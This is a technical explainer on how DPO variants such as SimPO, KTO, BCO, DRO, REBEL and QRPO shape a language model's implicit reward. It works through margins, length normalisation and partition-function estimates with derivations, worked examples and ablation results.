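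which is the policy that a single round with β/k would give. In the example, two rounds lead to (0.037, 0.163, 0.801). Measured against the latest reference, the implicit rewards of C and A still differ by 2, but measured against the original they differ by 4.

If the reference model is updated indefinitely, the policy's only final optimum is to always choose the best response. Each update resets all implicit rewards to zero, and training then widens the reward gap again on every pair where annotators favour one response. To read a reward from such a model, a developer therefore needs to know which reference the last round used and whether that round had converged.

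## How do margins and length normalisation change the learned reward?

A margin makes the fitted difference between two rewards larger than the log-odds of the annotators' preference. Length normalisation in effect gives each response its own β, so the trained model no longer maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Neither follows from the derivation of DPO. SimPO uses both, and many recent open models use length normalisation alone.

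### A margin breaks the link to preference probabilities

Let d be the first response's reward minus the second's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first wins with probability σ(d) and the second with probability σ(−d), which add up to 1. A loss with margin γ replaces these with σ(d − γ) and σ(−d − γ). If d is 0 and γ is 1, each is about 0.27, so they add up to about 0.54 instead of 1.

The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise to both rewards and choosing the response with the higher total. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) prove that σ(d − γ) is the probability that the first response's noisy reward exceeds the second's by more than γ. The missing 0.46 is therefore the probability that the two noisy rewards differ by less than 1, which an annotator might call a tie. But preference pairs contain no ties, so the loss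 assigns probability to an outcome that never occurs in the data.

Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call the margin in a Bradley-Terry model "home advantage". A home advantage h belongs to the home team whoever wins, so that team's probabilities of winning and losing are σ(d + h) and σ(−d − h), which add up to 1. SimPO instead subtracts γ from the reward of whichever response won, so its two probabilities don't add up to 1. The reference gap in DPO works like a real home advantage, because its sign reverses when the two responses swap places.

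### How much larger do the reward gaps become?

Suppose a fraction p of labels favour the first response. The average loss is

−p log σ(d − γ) − (1 − p) log σ(−d − γ).

It is lowest where p σ(γ − d) = (1 − p) σ(γ + d). With g = e^(−γ), this is a quadratic equation in e^d, and its positive solution is

e^d = [2p − 1 + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)g²)] / (2(1 − p)g).

Without a margin, g is 1 and the formula reduces to p/(1 − p), the ordinary odds. The table lists the resulting reward gap d.

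| Labels favouring the first response | No margin | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 7.58 |

The margin preserves the order of the two responses but exaggerates the strength of the preference. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses SimPO as a baseline with γ = 3. At that setting, a 60% preference gives a gap of 2.32, which would mean a 91% preference if read as log-odds.

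Rescaling the rewards can't undo this, because a margin of 1 multiplies the gap by about 1.86 when annotators are almost evenly split but adds about 1 when they nearly all agree. As a result, the best gaps for different pairs may be incompatible. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, a margin of 1 gives a best gap of 1.65 for both B over A and C over B, but 2.88 for C over A. The two smaller gaps add up to 3.30, not 2.88, so no set of three rewards fits all the pairs, even though the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, C ends up 3.08 above A, and other mixes of comparisons give different gaps. Ordinary DPO has this problem only when the model or the labels violate its assumptions.

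With one label per pair, the reward gap that minimises the loss is infinite even without a margin. The margin determines how long a pair continues to influence training. The gradient weight on a pair falls to 0.1 at a gap of 2.2 without a margin and at a gap of 3.2 with a margin of 1.

### Margins that depend on the strength of preference

A constant margin treats a slight improvement like a large one. Amini and colleagues instead use

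margin = α log(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response),

where the scores come from human ratings or an automatic classifier. They call this margin an offset, but it is unrelated to the reward offset.

The logarithm is negative when the scores differ by less than 1. In the film-review experiment, a negative review scores at most 0.5 and a positive one between 1.5 and 2. With α = 1, a pair with one review of each kind gets a margin between 0 and 0.69, while a pair of positive reviews gets −0.69 or less. A negative margin shrinks the fitted gap, so the model learns less from pairs with similar scores.

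Without the logarithm, the learned reward would be easier to interpret. The margin would change sign when the responses were swapped, and the fitted gap would equal the annotators' log-odds plus α times the score difference. Amini and colleagues also tested this version, which reached a sentiment reward of about 0.8 only at a KL divergence of around 1. The logarithmic version reached that reward at a divergence of 0.4.

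They judged the method by its trade-off between reward and KL divergence. On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, it accounted for 66% to 100% of the best trade-offs, depending on the amount of data. In reducing toxic text with GPT-Neo 2.7B, it accounted for all of them with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs but 57% with 10,000. On 100 test prompts for summarisation with GPT-J 6B, its win rate against DPO ranged from 48% to 62% across five sampling temperatures.

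Those models date from 2021 or earlier. A newer test of a constant margin also found little benefit. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B trained with a constant margin won 52.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement on plain DPO. The test had 224 prompts, so chance could easily produce that difference.

### Length normalisation gives each response its own β

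Length-normalised DPO divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, n:

(β/n) log(πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)).

SimPO also divides by the response length n, but applies this to the log-probability. In both cases, β/n replaces β. With β = 5, the effective coefficient is 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token one.

To see what this does to the derivation, suppose that the normalised log-ratio equals the true reward minus a constant c(x) for each prompt. Solving for the policy gives

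π(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(n (r(x,y) − c(x))/β).

In the original derivation, the constant contributed the same factor, 1/Z(x), to every response. Here its contribution depends on n, so dividing by a single partition function no longer makes the probabilities add up to one. A suitable c(x) still exists, but it has to be found by solving an equation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) writes SimPO's reward with a partition function that depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels. A constant does cancel, but it isn't the partition function of a KL-regularised objective.

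The normalised log-ratio can therefore still recover differences in reward if the model and data are unlimited. The policy, however, now maximises a different objective:

E[r(x,y)] − β Σ (πref(y|x)/n) × (w log w − w + 1),

where w is the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's, and the sum runs over every response. The penalty for changing a response's probability is divided by its length, so long responses can move further from the reference model.

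For example, suppose a prompt has one bad response with reward 0 and two good ones with reward 1. The reference model makes all three equally likely. The bad response and one good response have 100 tokens each, and the other good response has 200. Ordinary DPO with β = 1 gives each good response a probability of 42%. Length-normalised DPO with β = 100, which has the same effective coefficient for the 100-token responses, gives the shorter good response 39% and the longer one 46%. The trained model would thus produce the longer one more often, even if annotators considered the two equally good.

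### Why divide by length at all?

*Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a small language model, gives a common reason for length normalisation. The summed log-ratio grows with the number of tokens, so the reward gap between responses of different lengths partly reflects length rather than quality. This can happen during training, but not at DPO's exact optimum. There, the summed log-ratios differ by the true reward difference whatever the lengths, because a long response needs a smaller change per token to reach the same total. But training stops before that point, and an update that changes every token's log-ratio by the same amount changes a long response's total the most.

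The problem is worse without a reference model. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a 200-token response scores 100 lower than a 100-token one, regardless of quality. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which includes nearly the same length penalty, so the penalty mostly cancels. This may be why *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized", although the DPO loss sums the token log-probabilities rather than averaging them.

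Length normalisation also makes SimPO's margin apply to the difference in average log-probability per token, rather than in the total. Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1.6 for Mistral 7B. With these values, the reward gap equals the margin when the chosen response's average is 0.8 higher than the rejected one's. For two 500-token responses, that is a difference of 400 in total log-probability.

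### A length penalty that keeps the derivation intact

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, control length by changing the reward itself. They subtract α for every token, so the model maximises

E[r(x,y) − αn] − β KL(π‖πref).

The original derivation applies with r − αn in place of r. The partition function changes but still depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. The loss on a pair becomes

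−log σ(β log-ratio of chosen − β log-ratio of rejected + α(n(chosen) − n(rejected))).

The added term changes sign when the responses swap places, so the probabilities of preferring each response add up to 1. The implicit reward now equals the annotators' reward minus αn, up to an offset, and adding αn back recovers what the annotators preferred. Suppose annotators choose a response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and it is 100 tokens longer than the alternative. With α = 0.01, the penalty cancels that difference, and the model learns no preference between the two. The method doesn't separate a preference for the extra content from a preference for length itself, so the developer has to decide how much to subtract.

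Park and colleagues tested the penalty on Pythia 2.8B with dialogue and summarisation data. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones (an average of 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens in the dialogue data), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The penalty brought lengths much closer to those of the starting model. The penalised models' win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summarisation than those of DPO models with the same average answer length. Without matching for length, the penalty made no statistically significant difference to the win rate.

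### What did SimPO's ablations show?

Meng and colleagues compared these approaches in 2024. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for two versions of Mistral 7B.

| Method | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' penalty | 17.4% | 27.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

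Removing length normalisation from SimPO hurt performance most, and the model began to write long, repetitive text. Removing the margin lowered the win rate by 4.7 points on the base model but only 1.2 on the instruct model, where the margin had been 0.3. Raising the margin always increased the share of held-out pairs that SimPO's reward ranked correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

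The team also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which was close to the value before preference training.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) reports less favourable findings about length. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several methods and compared its responses with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. SimPO produced shorter responses than DPO on average, but the implicit reward of its responses rose just as steeply with length. The rise was much weaker for QRPO and REBEL, which train on numerical scores instead of preferences. The scores came from a reward model designed to resist length bias, and the researchers suggest that converting them to preference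 labels removes this protection.

Their measurement uses the summed log-ratio for every method, including SimPO, which trains on an average. If SimPO raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, its own reward would rise by the same amount for a 100-token and a 500-token response, while the summed log-ratio would rise by 1 and 5 respectively. The measured length bias is therefore in the reward for which SimPO's policy would be optimal under the KL-regularised objective, and may not be present in the reward that SimPO trains.

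The same experiments gave every method an equal tuning budget, and SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from zero to 7.6 points. On LeetCode programming problems, SimPO passed 22.3% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the starting model.

### What do recent open models use?

Open training recipes now often use length normalisation, but they usually keep the reference model and omit the margin. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *When Data is the Algorithm* followed *Tulu 3*'s recommendation and used β = 5 for most of the models it trained. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Limite 1B* also use length-normalised DPO with β = 5.

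Not all DPO recipes normalise by length. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes DPO with summed log-probabilities and β = 0.5. The length-normalised recipes with β = 5 in effect divide β by the response length, so their coefficient on the summed log-probabilities equals LLM-jp's only for a ten-token response. For a 500-token response, their coefficient is 0.01, and LLM-jp's is 50 times as large.

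Such differences make ablations hard to compare. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its own DPO variant significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that the change effectively reduces β. Normalising by length without raising β divides the coefficient for a 500-token response by 500, so such a test may measure the effect of a lower β more than the effect of normalisation.

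Averaging over tokens can also hide large changes in a response's probability. Im and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and found that most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, yet it lowers the average log-ratio of a 500-token response by only 0.02. To address this, they combined length normalisation with a penalty that keeps the pair's combined length-normalised probability close to its original value, which reduced the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood.

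Developers can also control length through the data. The Olmo 3 team limited length differences within preference pairs, which shortened the model's answers but somewhat reduced its benchmark performance. This approach leaves the loss unchanged, so the implicit reward keeps its usual meaning.

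## What replaces the partition function when responses are rated singly?

When a user gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, there is no second response to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) does not cancel. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) replaces this term with an estimate of the KL divergence, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) replaces it with one running average for all prompts, and Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) trains a second network to predict it for each prompt. Because KTO and BCO do not estimate the term itself, their learned reward can reflect how easy the prompt is as well as how good the response is.

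Developers accept this difficulty because single ratings are plentiful. Richemond and colleagues point out that users can supply far more ratings than paid annotators can supply comparisons. They add that comparisons get harder as models improve, since annotators must choose between two strong responses.

### One offset for an easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose users approve of a response with probability σ(r(x,y)). The reward is then the log-odds of approval, and a reward of zero means 50% approval. Writing the reward as the implicit reward plus β log Z(x) gives

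P(user approves) = σ(β log(π*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)).

KTO and BCO instead subtract a number δ from the implicit reward inside σ. To match the formula, δ would have to be −β log Z(x), which is low for prompts the reference model answers well and high for prompts it answers badly.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a deployed model that is good at writing and bad at coding. Suppose users approve of its responses to one writing prompt 90% of the time and to one coding prompt 10% of the time. If all responses to a prompt were equally good, the RLHF optimum would be the reference model. But with δ = 0 for both prompts and β = 1, a classifier fits the ratings best when every rated writing response becomes nine times as likely and every rated coding response one-ninth as likely.

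The same thing happens when quality varies. In the table, each prompt has a better and a worse kind of response, equally likely under the reference model. The ratings cover only a few of the possible responses, so probability can move between the rated responses and the rest.

| Response | Approval | Log-odds of approval | Correct implicit reward | Fitted with a shared offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
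| Writing, better | 95% | 2.94 | 0.43 | 2.94 |
| Writing, worse | 85% | 1.73 | −0.78 | 1.73 |
| Coding, better | 15% | −1.73 | 0.43 | −1.73 |
| Coding, worse | 5% | −2.94 | −0.78 | −2.94 |

The correct values are the same for both prompts because log Z (2.51 for writing and −2.17 for coding) accounts for the difference in ease. With a shared offset, the worse writing response becomes 5.7 times as likely as before, although its probability should roughly halve. The better coding response drops to 18% of its original probability instead of becoming 1.5 times as likely.

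The last column predicts approval correctly and has the right differences within each prompt. But an implicit reward cannot include an offset for the prompt, because its own partition function is always 1. The model can fit these ratings only by moving probability from unrated writing responses to unrated coding responses.

### KTO's reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss on one response is

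- thumbs-up: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(log-ratio − z₀))]
- thumbs-down: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − log-ratio))]

where the weights λ_D and λ_U are 1 by default. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model on that prompt.

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the model's own responses. At the RLHF optimum, β log Z(x) therefore appears in both the implicit reward and βz₀, and it cancels:

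β × log-ratio − βz₀ = r(x,y) − (average reward of the model's responses to x).

An exact reference point thus removes the partition function, but the remaining score is relative, whereas a thumbs-up is an absolute judgement. Users approve of most responses to writing prompts, including those below the model's average. The KL divergence also doesn't show whether a prompt is easy or hard, because adding an offset to a prompt's rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. In the example, the divergence is 0.15 for both prompts, whereas the correct values of δ are −2.51 and 2.17.

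KTO's loss also discards the strength of approval. If users approve of a response with probability p, both weights are 1 and u stands for β(log-ratio − z₀), the average loss is

p + (1 − 2p)σ(u).

When a response's approval rate p is above 50%, the loss keeps falling as u grows, and when p is below 50%, it keeps falling as u shrinks. Training therefore pushes u up without limit for a response with 51% approval, just as it does for one with 99%. The 50% threshold changes with the weights on the two kinds of rating. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D, the weight on thumbs-up ratings, to between 10 and 15 when thumbs-down ratings outnumber thumbs-up ratings ten to one. At λ_D = 10, raising u lowers the loss for any response with more than 9% approval.

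Training doesn't reach these infinite targets, partly because the gradient shrinks as u moves away from 0. The weight on an example is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at u = 0 but only 0.007 at u = 5 or u = −5. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a thumbs-up on a response with a very low implicit reward may be a mistake. They concede that KTO may also fail to learn from difficult examples that are needed to recover the true reward.

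They also prove that when annotators contradict one another, a KTO update with equal weights always raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the minority's. DPO's first update does the same, but DPO stops at the RLHF optimum, which can still favour the minority's choice, as in the earlier example with a reference gap of −3.

### How the code estimates the reference point

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. KTO's code instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt and calculates

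ẑ₀ = max(0, average log-ratio of the mismatched pairs).

All examples in the batch share the same reference point, so it is no longer specific to a particular prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid estimating it from each prompt's own response because people often selected those responses as especially good or bad, which gives them extreme log-ratios.

They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, and that replacing negative values with zero biases it upwards but lowers its variance. The average log-ratio is a KL divergence only if the current model wrote the responses. In the earlier three-response example, the divergence at the optimum is 0.323, but averaging the same log-ratios over the reference model's responses gives −0.327, which the code would replace with zero. Mismatched responses are even less like the current model's own, because they answer a different question.

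The code also treats ẑ₀ as a constant when it computes gradients, so training cannot lower the loss by changing the reference point directly. According to the paper, its role is purely "to control the loss saturation". With an exact reference point, a model that raised the implied reward of all its responses to a prompt would make no progress, because the KL divergence would rise too. An estimate from unrelated responses may not reflect that rise.

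Ethayarajh and colleagues allow setting ẑ₀ to 0 if the reference model has had supervised training on the same responses that KTO treats as desirable, because the estimate then soon approaches zero anyway. Otherwise, they consider the estimate necessary.

The TRL library follows the paper on both points. Hugging Face's *kto trainer*, a copy of the library's code from August 2025, averages the mismatched log-ratios, blocks gradients through them, averages again across processors and only then replaces a negative result with zero. The current documentation, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, still describes mismatched pairs. It recommends at least four examples per step because smaller batches give a poor KL estimate. It also lists the loss "apo_zero_unpaired", which the 2025 code implements as KTO with the reference point fixed at zero.

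Some later work defines the reference point as shared across prompts. *ToolRec* (2026), which uses KTO to train query recommendations for on-device assistants, defines it as the expected KL divergence over the whole dataset. This is closer to the code than the original definition, but it gives every prompt the same offset.

### BCO's bound on the DPO loss

Jung and colleagues treat the implicit reward as the score of a binary classifier. With h for the implicit reward, the loss is −log σ(h − δ) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(δ − h) for a thumbs-down. They connect it to DPO through an inequality that holds for any numbers a and b:

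σ(a)σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−a−b)) < 1/(1 + e^(−a−b)) = σ(a + b).

Let h₁ be the implicit reward of a chosen response and h₂ that of a rejected one. Setting a = h₁ − δ and b = δ − h₂ makes δ cancel in the sum, and taking negative logarithms gives

−log σ(h₁ − h₂) < −log σ(h₁ − δ) − log σ(δ − h₂).

The left side is the DPO loss on the pair, and the right side is the sum of two losses that each need only one response. Lowering the right side therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

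The inequality holds for every δ, but a poor choice makes the bound too loose to be of much use. If the implicit rewards are 6 for the preferred response and 4 for the rejected one, the DPO loss is 0.13, while the bound is 4.02 with δ = 0 and 0.63 with δ = 5. Jung and colleagues prove that the midpoint of the two rewards, here 5, is the best choice for a pair. A response rated singly has no partner, so BCO averages the implicit rewards of approved and disapproved responses separately and sets δ halfway between the two averages. A moving average keeps δ stable during training.

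Minimising the bound gives a different solution from DPO's. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 73% of the time, and a developer turns each comparison into a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. The first response then has 73% approval and the second 27%. The classifier's loss is lowest when the first response's implicit reward is 1 above δ and the second's is 1 below it, a gap of 2. DPO would learn a gap of 1 from the same judgements.

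The bound also assumes that both kinds of rating come from the same prompts. To correct for a mismatch, BCO multiplies the loss on each thumbs-down by

p⁺(x)/p⁻(x),

the prompt's share of the thumbs-up data divided by its share of the thumbs-down data. Few prompts recur exactly, so Jung and colleagues train a small classifier on text embeddings to predict which of the two datasets a prompt came from. If the datasets are the same size, the predicted odds equal the ratio. The correction assumes that the two datasets differ only in their prompts, not in the responses that a given prompt receives.

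In the two-prompt example, with 100 ratings per prompt, writing has 90 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Each thumbs-down gets a weight of 9, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down each total 90. Coding has 10 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down, and each thumbs-down gets a weight of 1/9, so each side totals 10. The fitted implicit rewards become 0.75 and −0.46 for writing and 0.46 and −0.75 for coding, much closer to the correct 0.43 and −0.78. The reweighting removes most of the effect of ease, even though δ is still shared. But coding now has only one-ninth of writing's total weight, so the model learns less about coding, which it handles worse.

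### DRO's value for each prompt

DRO fits the equation from the derivation directly. Its loss on a response with score r is proportional to

(r − V(x) − β × log-ratio)²,

where V(x) is the output of a second network that sees only the prompt. Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique optimum if the data cover every response that the reference model can produce. There, the policy is π* and V(x) is β log Z(x).

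When a thumbs-up scores 1 and a thumbs-down scores 0, the squared loss fits the approval rate rather than its log-odds. In the example with β = 1, V is 0.90 for writing and 0.10 for coding. On both prompts, the implicit reward is about 0.05 for the better response and −0.05 for the worse one. A difference of 0.1 in implicit reward now means a difference of 10 percentage points in approval.

Subtracting the wrong function of the prompt is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in DRO an inaccurate V(x) biases the policy because another model may have written the rated responses. Replacing V with 0.5 for both prompts would give implicit rewards of 0.45 and 0.35 for writing and −0.35 and −0.45 for coding, so the shared-offset problem would return.

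The coverage condition is hard to meet when each prompt has only one rating. V(x) could then equal the score, which would bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. DRO can learn from such data only if the value network generalises across similar prompts instead of memorising each score.

### Do the replacements matter in experiments?

Removing or simplifying these terms usually makes the trained model worse. The table gives ablations from the three original papers and a more recent one. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Jung and colleagues measured win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, and the other win rates are against the model before preference training.

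| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO: add the reference point | GSM8K accuracy | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| KTO: add the reference point | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | 49.0% | 52.6% |
| BCO: add the running offset | Win rate | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| BCO: add the offset and reweighting | Win rate | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| DRO: several values instead of one per batch | Win rate | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Diffusion model: add the batch average | Win rate | 60.6% | 65.9% |

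The last row comes from *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025). Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right, and their exact response probabilities are intractable. The paper trains LLaDA 8B Instruct with a version of KTO that replaces the log-probabilities with estimates of a lower bound. The reference point is the average estimated log-ratio of the rated responses in each batch, with no mismatched pairs and no clamp at zero. Across three settings, using this reference point raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points compared with using none.

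Jindal and colleagues prove that, among offsets shared by a whole batch, the batch average minimises the variance that the estimates add to the centred scores. This is a good reason to centre the scores, but it doesn't address differences between prompts. Their data can't reveal that problem either, because they used ratings derived from preference pairs, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did in their ablation. If each prompt contributes one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, no prompt looks easier than another.

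Jung and colleagues tested the problem more directly with StableLM 2 1.6B. They took extra approved responses from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and extra rejected ones from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. In one mix, only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of response, so 87.5% of the ShareGPT responses were approved, compared with 12.5% of the FLAN responses. Compared with the model before preference training, KTO and BCO without reweighting both did worse on FLAN prompts, as expected from the two-prompt example, while full BCO did better.

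The shape of the loss also matters, but the evidence conflicts. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) credits BCO with preserving informative gradients across examples. For an approved response with h − δ = −5, BCO's gradient weight is 0.99, whereas KTO's factor at the same distance from its reference point is 0.007. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a logarithmic loss like BCO's, GSM8K accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Jung and colleagues found the reverse on a dialogue dataset. KTO achieved only about half of DPO's gain there, and the logarithmic loss with a running offset did much better.

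Training on only one response per prompt does not necessarily hurt performance. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with KTO on the OpenAssistant dataset, keeping a single response for each prompt, which reduced the data by 72%. The model's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs, although the 90% confidence intervals overlap.

DRO also beat KTO in direct comparisons, winning 63.4% of them with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The value network can't explain the whole advantage, because DRO trained on numerical scores, while KTO received only whether each score was above the batch average. The ablation in the table is a cleaner test, since both versions used the same scores and separate policy and value networks. The version with several values per batch beat the other 54.9% of the time.

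## How accurately must the partition function be estimated?

The estimate of β log Z(x) has to be accurate to within a fraction of β when a developer trains on a fixed set of scored responses. Almost any estimate works if the model instead trains on responses it has just written, because the error averages out.

The question arises for methods that use numerical scores, such as a reward model's output or the share of tests that a program passes. Rearranging the formula for π* gives a target for each response's implicit reward, and the loss is the squared distance from it:

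(r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β × log-ratio)².

DRO uses this loss but replaces β log Z(x) with a second network, V(x). Other methods cancel the term, replace it with an average, or change the reward so that they can calculate it exactly.

### What an error in the estimate does

Suppose the code uses β log Z(x) + e, where e is the error for that prompt. A gradient step then moves the parameters in the direction

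2β × (r − β log Z − e − β × log-ratio) × ∇log π(y|x).

The error contributes −2βe ∇log π(y|x). Because e is the same for every response to the prompt, its overall effect depends on the average of ∇log π over the training responses. In on-policy training, where the current model writes those responses, this average is zero:

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The remaining expression is the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, multiplied by 2β. Any function of the prompt can therefore replace β log Z(x) without changing the average update. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a term a baseline and choose it to reduce noise. Matrenok and colleagues add that the code must treat the sampled responses as fixed data when it differentiates the loss.

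In off-policy training the responses come from a source other than the model being trained, and the average of ∇log π over them is the supervised fine-tuning gradient. An estimate of Z that is too low therefore adds supervised training on every response in the data, good or bad, and one that is too high trains the model away from all of them.

The earlier example shows the size of the effect. Responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The table gives the policy that minimizes the loss with unlimited training responses from the reference model.

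| log Z used | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (term dropped) | 0.307, 0.336, 0.357 | 0.955 |
| 1.027 (correct) | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.027 |
| 2.054 (twice the correct value) | 0.067, 0.121, 0.812 | 0.852 |

On-policy training would reach the middle row in all three cases.

Real datasets contain only a tiny share of the possible responses, so the model can also fit the shifted targets by moving probability to or from responses outside the data. The probability of every response in the data is then wrong by a factor of exp(−e/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 changes each probability by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 0.5 by a factor of about 150. This affects what the model writes, but differences in implicit reward between two scored responses to the same prompt are still correct because both have the same error.

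### Why sampling rarely gives an accurate value

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so the obvious approach is to sample n responses and take the average. Matrenok and colleagues analyse this for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. For large n, the standard deviation of the estimated log Z is about

√((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n).

For a reward standard deviation of σ = 1 and β = 0.1, they estimate that each prompt needs roughly 10^40 samples, although the formula gives e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. The average is so hard to estimate because it depends mostly on responses with rewards near σ²/β, which is 10 standard deviations above the mean. The reference model would write a response that good about once in 10^23 attempts.

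The ratio of σ to β determines how hard it is to estimate log Z. To bring the standard deviation of the estimate down to 0.1, a developer needs about 170 samples if σ/β is 1, 5,400 if it is 2 and 810,000 if it is 3. Matrenok and colleagues expect the same problem for any reward distribution with a right tail.

Rewards with an upper limit are easier. If a response either passes (reward 1) or fails (reward 0), and the reference model passes a share p of the time, then

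Z(x) = 1 − p + p exp(1/β).

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, β log Z is 0.93. Estimating p as 0.4 would give 0.91, an error of only about a quarter of β. The error is larger for hard prompts. If p is 0.001, a sample of 100 responses will usually contain no passes, and the estimate of β log Z will be 0 instead of 0.31. That error makes every response in the data about 23 times too likely.

### REBEL cancels the term

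REBEL, a method that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes two scored responses to one prompt and fits the difference:

(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β × (log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂))².

The partition function cancels exactly in REBEL, as it does in DPO. Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the size of the difference in score between two responses, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model to infer that size from labels.

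The drawback is that REBEL, like DPO, constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the update can lower the probability of one response even when both are better than anything the model currently writes. Both probabilities can also fall together, as in DPO. A loss with the correct Z gives each response its own target, which prevents this for the responses it fits.

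### QRPO changes the reward to make Z exact

Matrenok and colleagues' own method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. If the rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. The partition function is then the same for every prompt:

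Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so training begins by raising the probability of responses that beat at least 77% of the reference model's responses and lowering the probability of the rest. The threshold is 95% at β = 0.01 and 99% at β = 0.001.

The experimental results are consistent with these thresholds. In one preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With β = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With β at 0.01 or below, both became less likely, as they should when the threshold is above both averages. The fall in the chosen responses' probability is part of the correct solution here, although it can be a sign of trouble in DPO.

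That solution has its own risk, because the loss doesn't control which responses gain the lost probability. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results with β = 0.0003, where nearly every update on a response from the reference model lowers that response's probability. They relied on the model to generalise towards better responses, and they saw models trained with small β improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. For training on many tasks, they recommend a larger β and several rounds of new data.

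QRPO still has to estimate the quantiles. With n reference responses, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true quantile. For a median response and n = 10, this is 0.16, which is larger than β = 0.1. But the error is as likely to be positive as negative, so it tends to cancel across prompts. By contrast, a sampled estimate of log Z is usually too low because it misses rare high rewards. Matrenok and colleagues needed only one to three reference responses per prompt for their best chat models, although using more helped when the reference model had also written the training responses.

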